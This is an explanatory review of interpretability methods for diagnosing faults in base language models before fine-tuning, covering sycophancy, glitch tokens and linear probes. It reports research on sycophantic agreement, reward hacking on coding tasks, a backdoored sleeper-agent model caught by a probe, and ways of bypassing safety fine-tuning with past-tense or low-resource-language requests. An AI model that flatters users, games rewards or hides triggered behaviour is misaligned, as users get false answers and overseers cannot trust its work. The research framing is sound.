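# Interpretability tools for diagnosing unexpected behaviour in pretrained language models before fine-tuning

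## What is a pretrained model, and why examine it before fine-tuning?

A pretrained language model, or base model, is a neural network that has learned to predict text and has had no further training. Developers train it on trillions of words from web pages, books, academic papers and code. They then turn it into a chatbot or a coding agent by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller body of chosen material. The finished models sometimes behave in ways that nobody intended, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, reciting private text, or cheating on tasks. Researchers can use tools from interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, to trace such behaviour to its source. They can apply these tools to the base model, before fine-tuning has hidden a fault or added new ones.

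### Pretraining and the stages that follow

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining the network receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that define the network, so as to raise the probability of the token that did come next. For a text of T tokens it minimises the loss

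$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position t. The loss rewards prediction and nothing else, but good prediction takes knowledge. To continue a worked solution to "347 × 28", as Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a network needs some method for multi-digit multiplication.

Post-training, the series of fine-tuning stages that follows pretraining, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on sample dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Next comes preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that this network scores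 highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second network and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as the result of a sum or code that passes its tests.

Pretraining takes far more time and data than post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, says that work on its first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days, with about 47 spent on the base model and nine on post-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) counts roughly 0.65 billion tokens in the sample dialogues for the earlier OLMo 2, compared with four trillion in pretraining. Outsiders can examine these models before fine-tuning because the developers publish checkpoints, which are copies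 of the weights saved at different points in training. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, a base model trained on about ten trillion tokens, also comes with intermediate checkpoints, training data and logs. Many developers release much less. For example, Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, has no public base version.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. As an example, we can follow the last token, "is", in the input "The capital of France is".

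The model first looks the token up in a table, the embedding, which returns a list of several thousand numbers. This list is the start of the residual stream, a running record at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

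Here $h$ is the residual stream, Attn is the attention block and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the feed-forward block. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query from "is", and a key and a value from "is" and every token before it. It multiplies the query with each key, converts the results into weights that sum to one, uses those weights to average the values, and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". A head that puts most of its weight on "France" therefore brings information about France to the position where the model makes its prediction.

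The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (the original transformer set negative values to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the long list are the neurons. Stored facts often enter here, so the information that favours "Paris" may come from a feed-forward block. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

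Each block only adds to the stream, so the final state is the sum of the embedding and all the blocks' outputs. A researcher can therefore examine how much each block raised or lowered the score of "Paris".

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token. Much of interpretability treats this list as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Single neurons are hard to study because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions in this space instead. If v is a vector of length one, the product $h \cdot v$ measures how far an activation h extends along v. When that number is high on rude text and low on polite text, v may represent rudeness. To test this, a researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations, a technique called steering, and checks whether the output becomes ruder. Barez and colleagues count a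 direction as a feature of the model only if it both predicts the concept and affects behaviour when someone changes it. They caution that even such a direction may be one of several representations of the concept, and use the direction that controls refusal as an example.

### Three kinds of unexpected behaviour

Some defects are already visible in what the base model writes, before any fine-tuning. One example is verbatim memorisation. A base model given the opening of a passage that appeared often in its training text may continue it word for word, which is serious if the passage is somebody's medical record. Anyone with the opening words can check for this.

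A pretrained model can show a tendency under some prompts and hardly at all under others. Šekrst sampled continuations from OLMo 2's one-billion-parameter base model throughout its pretraining and counted those written in the first person as an AI. Of these 765 continuations, 74 percent came from prompts that opened a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was "Are you conscious?", the rate was 0.8 percent. A tester who tried only that question would have concluded that the base model had almost no tendency to write as an AI.

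The hardest faults to catch before fine-tuning are susceptibilities, which appear in a model's behaviour only after a particular kind of fine-tuning. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. They took 1,000 factual questions that OLMo-3-7B answered correctly, challenged each answer in eleven wordings, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. The rate was 12 percent after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 32 percent after direct preference optimization (DPO). Yet only 4 percent of the DPO examples had more than one turn, and they found none in which an assistant gave in to a mistaken user. Another example is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data such as insecure code produces broadly malicious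 answers.

The choice of tool depends on whether the problem is a defect, a disposition or a susceptibility. Ordinary testing can reveal a defect, and interpretability then helps to find its cause. A disposition is difficult to find because testers must know which prompts to try or detect the tendency without them. A susceptibility has to be predicted from both the model and the planned training.

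### Why prompting a base model is an incomplete test

Asking a base model questions can mislead an examiner, because the model continues documents and may well follow a question with another question. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who can write a vast range of characters, including real people, fictional villains and science-fiction robots. The prompt implies a kind of text and a speaker, and the model writes a continuation to match. A menacing reply may therefore mean only that the prompt resembled the start of a thriller.

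A pretrained model therefore has no default assistant to question. Researchers who want one have to write it into the prompt, for example by including sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used this method on the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 to set up a helpful, honest assistant and, separately, a dismissive, sarcastic character called "Fred". Both ran on the same weights, so whether the model is polite depends on which character the prompt sets up.

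Šekrst tested how much framing matters by asking base models about an AI's consciousness in five ways, including a plain question, a line of fiction and a request to explain a quotation. At the end of OLMo 2's pretraining on four trillion tokens, the share of answers denying consciousness differed by 43 percentage points between framings. Framing still mattered after fine-tuning. The finished assistant referred to itself as an AI in 34 percent of its answers with its chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, and in 5 percent without it.

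Base models can also disrupt tests by not answering in the expected form. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, had to filter out replies in which base models went on to invent their own questions. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, avoided free text by measuring the probabilities of the answer letters A to D. When they did let the models write, the letter almost always matched the one indicated by the probabilities, but Mistral's base model wrote no letter on up to a tenth of the questions in some datasets.

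Besides these practical problems, behavioural tests have a logical one. Barez and colleagues point out that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Examining a model's internals may reveal things that prompts miss. In a related experiment, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took the direction associated with the assistant character in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and steered the corresponding base models along it. The completions shifted towards helpful human types. This suggests that much of the assistant's character exists before post-training and that the association with being an AI comes later. However, finding the direction required the instruction-tuned models, so someone with only a base model would not have had it.

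### How much a base model has already seen

All of this assumes a clear separation between pretraining and what follows, and for older models the separation is fairly clear. The Pile, a training corpus assembled before chatbot transcripts were common, has no instances of the phrase "as an AI language model" in about 383 billion tokens. Dolma, a later corpus that Šekrst used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, has 0.28 per billion tokens, compared with about 2,660 per billion in the dialogues for supervised fine-tuning. Chatbot phrases had therefore leaked into the newer pretraining text, but only in tiny amounts. Šekrst had expected OLMo 2's base model to deny being conscious more often as it trained on more of this text, but the rate of denials stayed flat over four trillion tokens.

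Developers of newer base models include assistant material on purpose. Olmo 3's base model goes through midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens between the main pretraining run and post-training. The midtraining text includes instructions with answers and written-out reasoning, "to lay groundwork for post-training". *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) also adds agent traces, which are records of a model calling tools and reading the results.

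Instruction data introduced before fine-tuning can change behaviour abruptly. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. They showed each checkpoint a short moral story with a verdict already filled in as the assistant's own, had the user state the opposite opinion, and measured how much more likely the model was to drop the verdict than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when the instruction data came in. The model was still a base model by the usual definition. The effect varies widely between models. Apertus v1 8B had instruction-style sources in its pretraining mix, but its figure stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

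"Before fine-tuning" is therefore a matter of degree, because a model labelled "base" may already have been fine-tuned. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of cheating in reinforcement learning, the "base" stage of one model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used models from late 2024, the last generation before RLVR became routine, so that any cheating would come from the experiment's own training. Pretraining data matters too. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which contains very little chatbot text, so a result from Pythia would mean something different from the same result in Olmo 3.

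### The case for early diagnosis

The fullest argument for examining models early comes from *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The title comes from film-making, where crews leave problems that arise on set for the editors to fix. Biderman, Khan and colleagues think AI developers do the same when a model misbehaves: they ask what further fine-tuning would suppress the behaviour and seldom ask why it developed.

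They argue first that the repairs are weak. Earlier studies had undone safety fine-tuning by training the model further on harmless data, or bypassed it by putting a forbidden request in the past tense or in a language with little training text. They also argue that the repairs leave the cause in place. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for "CEO", the company quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but did not change the model. For language models, they cite evidence that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning.

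They propose a science of how training produces behaviour, with progress measured by three abilities. The most modest is prediction, which means forecasting some property of the model before the run ends. The second is intervention, which means changing the course of training while it is under way, for instance by rebalancing the data when a bias starts to form. The most demanding is design, in which developers choose the properties they want and construct a training procedure that reliably produces them. Developers can already estimate the pretraining loss from model size and computing budget, but prediction works less well for memorisation. Partly trained checkpoints predicted what the final model would memorise better than fully trained smaller models did, but nobody can yet say reliably which passages a large model will retain.

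Biderman and colleagues respond to the objection that safety work cannot wait for theory while companies are deploying models. They agree that short-term fixes are often necessary but want the science to proceed alongside them. They also argue that engineering alone is not enough, because without the ability to predict results, success at one scale gives little guidance at the next. They criticize most interpretability research for describing one finished model, often at a single checkpoint. For example, neurons that fire for only one category of output once seemed a promising way to understand a network, but later work showed that they were left over from early training.

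There is stronger evidence that late repairs can fail than that early repairs work. Fixes made after pretraining can be easy to undo, but this does not prove that a change to pretraining would have lasted, and for most safety-relevant behaviour there is still little evidence that it would. Repeating pretraining also takes about five times as long as repeating post-training, based on Olmo 3's figures, so an early finding is most useful if it arrives while developers can still adjust the pretraining run, or if it changes how they fine-tune the model.

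### Faults that post-training brings in

A more basic limit of early diagnosis is that it can find only problems the model already has. Sycophancy and reward hacking, two of the best-known faults of AI assistants, get much of their final form from post-training.

Findings on sycophancy look contradictory unless the different behaviours covered by the term are separated. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. In one setup, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the model answered. They measured, in log-odds, the model's initial lead for its own answer over the suggested one and how much the claim reduced that lead, which they call the push. The answer can flip to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model that flips less often may therefore be just as easy to push but have started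 with a larger lead. Measured by the push, every base model shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from someone described as unreliable.

In the other arrangement, the user objected after the model answered by saying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint changed its answer more often than its base model did, at every level of initial certainty.

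Huang and Cai partly disagree, since they find that models in most of their lineages yield to an objection even before post-training. Their method may explain the difference. They write the assistant's first verdict themselves, and a model may be more likely to change that verdict than an answer it would have given anyway. Their more telling result is about which questions a model yields on. They measured how much of the error in predicting a released model's pattern of yielding could be removed by using an earlier checkpoint, beyond what behaviour without pressure already explained. For six released models facing an opposing opinion, the base model removed at most 15 percent of the error, while the released model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85 to 98 percent. Another model fine-tuned from the same base removed at most 44 percent. A base model may therefore show that models fine-tuned from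 it will yield to objections, but very little about which questions they will yield on.

Researchers also disagree about which stage of post-training is to blame. Yang and colleagues tested three model families and found that most of the sycophancy was present by the end of SFT. The SFT checkpoints scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained ones. Flattering and evasive advice rose most steeply, from 41–53 percent in the base models to 75–84 percent after SFT. However, the base models gave up correct answers under argument more often than the SFT models did. In OLMo-3-7B, Yang and colleagues found that this behaviour rose by only three points at the DPO stage, while Blank and colleagues found that it more than doubled. Yang's team used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, up to custom-made citations, and the SFT model already gave way 60 percent of the time, which left less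 room for an increase.

Blank and colleagues tested how preference data affects sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B. Half of the model's preference data paired answers from a large model, marked as better, with answers from a small one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone raised the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy rate from 12 percent to 35 percent, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6 percent. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, so inspecting its weights could not have predicted the difference. Across 15 training runs, the log-ratio of the sycophancy rates of the two models that wrote the data accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the result.

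Reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, depends even more on the training run, because the reward is what encourages cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced exploit-like solutions to a set of programming problems at a rate of 0.03 before the experiment's training and 0.38 after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.03 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.17 after reinforcement learning. A low starting rate therefore did not prevent later reward hacking. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts cheat, and finds that models that cheat more at the start do not necessarily reach onset sooner. Its forecasts of onset had a median error of 11.3 percent, but they used a few earlier reinforcement learning runs as well as the model about to be trained.

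## Which faults show in the vocabulary and weights?

One kind of defect can be detected in a base model's weights without prompting the model. Most models' vocabularies include tokens that almost never appeared in the pretraining data, and the weights that represent these tokens differ from those of other tokens. When a prompt contains one, the model may fail to repeat it, write about something else or produce gibberish. Researchers call such tokens "under-trained", or "glitch tokens" when referring to the odd behaviour. This defect can be diagnosed more fully than most because its cause is known, its effect on the weights can be measured, and a simple prompt can confirm the diagnosis.

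### How a token can miss its training

Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model and from a smaller collection of text. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes or characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A username that appears many thousands of times on one forum can become a token this way. If the developers then leave that forum out of the model's training text, the token stays in the vocabulary but never appears in training.

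BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. To form " TheNitromeFan", a username in GPT-2's vocabulary, it first had to form " TheNitrome", which is hardly ever needed once the longer token exists. A single document can be enough to add tokens to a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several Swiss German tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to one file of solutions to a word game.

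Each token has a row of numbers in the input embedding, and that row receives a learning signal only when the token appears in the text. If the token never appears, the row keeps its starting value, which is typically small, unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights by a tiny fraction at each step. If each step removes 0.003 percent, about 5 percent of the starting value remains after 100,000 steps.

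Each token also has a row in the output matrix, which turns the final residual stream h into scores. Training changes this row at every step, even for tokens that never appear. If the model gives token i a probability $p_i$ and some other token is correct, the update to row $w_i$ is

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, p_i\, h$$

where η is the learning rate. A token that is never correct only ever gets pushes of this kind, away from the current h. The rows of all unused tokens therefore drift in roughly the same direction.

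### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found these tokens by accident. They had clustered the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same few strange strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of them lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

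When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 gave evasive answers such as "I can't hear you", spelled out unrelated words, or replied with insults. Rumbelow and Watkins ran the whole vocabulary through that model, retested the few thousand failures on ChatGPT, and found 374 problem tokens. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The second group was mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

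They tentatively suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer had included shop databases, Reddit threads and game logs that were missing from the models' training text. One token, " davidjl", may come from the Reddit user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts on a forum for counting, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. By mid-February 2023 ChatGPT no longer showed the behaviour. The 2023 token list is now a ready-made test in garak, a program that scans models for weaknesses. This test reveals little about a model with a different tokenizer, which may split the same strings into ordinary tokens.

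### Detection from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned the accident into a procedure that works on any open-weight model with a BPE tokenizer. Using only the tokenizer, they first decode each token into text and encode the text again. If a different token comes back, ordinary text can never produce the original, so they list it separately as unreachable. They also set aside tokens that hold only part of a character, because these cannot be placed in a test prompt.

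Next they rank the remaining tokens by an indicator computed from the weights. In models with separate input and output matrices, the indicator is the length (norm) of the token's input row, and short rows are suspicious. Some models use one matrix for both purposes. For these, Land and Bartolo take n tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later use, and average their output rows $w_1, \dots, w_n$ to get a reference r:

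$$r = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{n}$$

They then compute the cosine distance between the row w of each token in the vocabulary and this average:

$$d(w) = 1 - \frac{w \cdot r}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the two point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

An invented example in two dimensions shows the calculation. Suppose two placeholders have the rows (0.2, −0.5) and (0.4, −0.3), so that the reference is (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5. A forum username has the row (0.5, −0.5). Its distance is

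$$1 - \frac{0.5 \times 0.3 + (-0.5)\times(-0.4)}{0.707 \times 0.5} \approx 0.01$$

The common word " house", at (0.8, 0.6), has a distance of 1 and is clearly trained. The rare word " quokka", at (0.8, −0.6), has a distance of only 0.04, although the model may handle it well.

Cases like " quokka" are why the last step is needed. Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens and test each with three prompts that would lead a model to write almost any normal token. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input and gives a long series of examples containing the token. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 percent on all three prompts. The prompts don't require instruction tuning, so they suit base models.

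OLMo v1.7 7B, an earlier relative of the Olmo 3 models, has public training data, so Land and Bartolo could check the indicators against how often each token actually appeared in training. The indicators followed these counts closely, for common tokens as well as rare ones. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those, about nine in ten, were among the 993 candidates selected by the 2 percent cut-off.

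They tested 24 models and found under-trained tokens in all of them, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. Nine of the models show the range:

| Model | Origin of tokenizer | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX, built on the Pile | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
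| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX, built on the Pile | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | its own | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma family | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma family | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

Pythia and OLMo make the most useful comparison. They share a tokenizer, but only Pythia was trained on the same corpus as the tokenizer, and OLMo has more than twelve times as many confirmed tokens. Similarly, GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, has three times as many as GPT-2 XL. For Qwen1.5, more than four fifths of the candidates failed, so the 2 percent cut-off probably missed many others.

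### Where the indicators fail

The norm is informative only under some training settings. The first OLMo release used no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to rely on the output rows for that model. Pythia's training applied decay only to weights in use, so the norms of its unused rows are small but not close to zero.

A token that appeared a few times in training is harder to catch than one that never appeared. Finke examined gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, in *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025). About 936 tokens had short rows, with norms around 2, as Finke expected of unused tokens. But a group of Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites had norms near 200, among the highest in the vocabulary. GPT-5 and its relatives could translate some of these phrases but failed completely on others, so a long row doesn't prove that a token works. One commenter objected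 that several factors affect the norm and that only controlled training runs could separate them.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a different detector, which looks for clusters of glitch tokens in embedding space, but on average it found only 63 percent of them. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead search for tokens that make the model's next-token predictions most uncertain, and they report better detection across ten models.

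### Counts in current models

Recent studies report far larger numbers, mainly because they count different things. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten instruction-tuned or chat models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. It asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By that standard, 12 to 20 percent of each vocabulary was faulty. Even with repetition as the only test, Qwen3.8-27B failed on 6.8 percent of its tokens.

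In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) used only a repetition test and found 4,743 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, for which Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20. Fan and colleagues gave the model one attempt at each of 31,771 tokens and required an exact answer, while Land and Bartolo tested 639 candidates, supplied many examples and counted only near-total failures. The higher count therefore does not mean that fine-tuning created thousands of faults. Many of the extra tokens may be word fragments that the model "corrects", like "bsite" in 2023.

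Fan and colleagues ran the same test on two versions of Mistral's 7B instruction-tuned model and counted 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attributed the drop to more training data. Glitch tokens still matter for safety. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4 percent of the time. The repair described below reduced this to 6.1 percent, which suggests that the tokens caused most of the unsafe answers.

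### Does fine-tuning repair them?

Ordinary fine-tuning should leave most of these tokens as they are, because the input row of a token missing from the fine-tuning data still gets no learning signal. The little direct evidence is consistent with this. A contributor to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) noticed that OpenAI's base model code-davinci-002 often answered "distribute" or "disperse" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Two models tuned from the same family reliably answered "distribute" and a third "disperse", while instruction-tuned models outside the family behaved quite differently. This is an informal observation about one token, but it is the pattern we would expect from an inherited fault.

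Fine-tuning a model on its glitch tokens can repair them, but it can also lower the model's scores on other tasks. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models on prompts that asked for each glitch token and supplied the right answer. When they updated all the weights, the average score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 31.4 to 25.5. They avoided this loss by training a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, that switches on only when a glitch token is present. The adapter repaired 87 percent of the tokens on average, but it had trained on the same tokens and style of prompt as the test, so the figure may partly reflect memorised answers. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, it repaired 71 percent.

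Further pretraining does not always fix under-trained tokens either, and adding tokens to improve a vocabulary can create new ones. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) added Estonian tokens to Llama-3.2-3B and continued pretraining on Estonian and English. When the tokens were chosen by the simplest method, their embeddings moved less than with the other methods, and weight decay pulled more of them towards zero.

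### Changing the tokenizer or working around it

These faults are best fixed before pretraining. Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the tokenizer on text that resembles the model's training text, process both the same way, run the decode-and-encode check, and look for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. For code models, *From Where Words Come* (2026) recommends limiting the influence of single large repositories. Variable names and their parts made up 44 percent of the under-trained tokens in the 3B version of StarCoder2. *MUTANT* (2025) reserves the last tenth of the vocabulary for multi-word tokens, and a small model trained with this tokenizer had far fewer glitch tokens than one trained with standard BPE.

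Deleting a bad token from an existing model can do more harm than good, because BPE may need it to build a good one. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, BPE builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produce glitch tokens in this model, they fixed 41 percent of those tokens but broke 6.5 percent of the normal ones, and the total number of faulty tokens rose. *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) avoids this by replacing only under-trained or unreachable tokens that no other token depends on. The replacements are vocabulary from a specialist field.

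*GlitchPatch* works around glitch tokens without changing the tokenizer or the model. For each glitch token, it searches for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text and that the model handles well, and stores it in a table. When the glitch token appears in a prompt, the program substitutes the stored sequence. This fixed 85 percent of glitch tokens without affecting normal ones. On practical tasks such as copying text or completing code, average accuracy for inputs with glitch tokens rose from 45 to 68 percent. Tang and colleagues also developed an alternative that edits the embeddings directly, described in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), but it fixed only 58 percent of glitch tokens in the same comparison. The substitution table depends on the exact weights, so developers who build one for a base model have to rebuild it after fine-tuning, which takes about two hours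 at most on eight A100 processors.

### Why few faults are this easy to find

Under-trained tokens are easier to diagnose than most faults. Each token has its own labelled row of weights, so an examiner knows where to look. Researchers can predict from the cause what the row should look like, and placeholder tokens provide examples of the fault in the same model. The behavioural test is easy to judge because the model either repeats the string or does not. If the training data is open, researchers can also count how often each token appears in it.

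Faults that involve ordinary tokens show none of these signs. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes a prompt, the words "see the below" and a dash, that led Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic assistant, to produce text that looked like someone else's request. The author suspects that the assistant was continuing an unfinished prompt as a base model would. Every word in the prompt is common, so a search for short or unusual embeddings would find nothing. The same search would miss a planted trigger made of everyday words. A tendency such as sycophancy has no embedding of its own, so to look for it inside a model, researchers have to collect examples with and without it and find which activations distinguish them.

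## What can a probe show that a model has learned?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations a language model computes while processing it. To build one, a researcher collects labelled examples, runs the model on them, saves the activations at one layer and trains the classifier on those. The model's weights stay fixed. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. The method suits base models because it doesn't require them to answer questions. But a probe cannot show on its own that the model uses the information, and much of the research on probing is about how to test whether it does.

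### Linear probes and differences of means

The most common design is the linear probe. For a property with two values, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where h is the activation, w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the property is present. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels more probable. The weights w then define a direction in activation space.

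A simpler method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples to get $\mu_+$, averages those of the negative examples to get $\mu_-$, and takes the difference as the direction. Scaled to length one, with a threshold t halfway between the two averages, this gives

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}, \qquad t = v \cdot \frac{\mu_+ + \mu_-}{2}$$

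A new activation counts as positive if $v \cdot h$ is greater than t.

Suppose activations have only two entries, and the averages are (2, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction v is (1, 0). The midpoint is (1, 1), which gives a threshold of 1. The dot product of a new activation, (1.5, 3), with v is 1.5, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The second entry, 3, does not affect the result, although it is far from 1, the average for both classes. A probe can therefore give a clear result for an activation unlike any in its examples.

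Training a linear probe finds the weights that best separate the examples, but those weights may depend on features that only happen to accompany the property being probed. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements identified truth directions better than other linear probes did.

A difference of means can also make an effective detector. Barez and colleagues describe its use on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The direction came from pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". None of the pairs contained the trigger, yet the detector reached an AUROC above 0.99, meaning a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time (chance is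 0.5). The detector's developers suggested that the trigger changed the activations so much that many other directions would have worked too. Probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested use the same basic methods.

### Control tasks

A probe has weights of its own, so it may learn the answers from its training examples instead of reading them from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They used ELMo, a pretrained language model from 2018, and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might always be a verb and "run" always a preposition. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

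$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate, but the large network could memorise random tags almost as well as it could identify parts of speech, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably help.

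Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there, not because that layer represents grammar better.

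A control task can rule out only the shortcut it is designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would let a model solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore does not explain their performance, though other shortcuts remain possible.

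### How easily a property can be extracted

Two probes can reach the same accuracy while one needs far more examples than the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this effort directly. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the message is shorter when the probe gives the correct labels higher probabilities.

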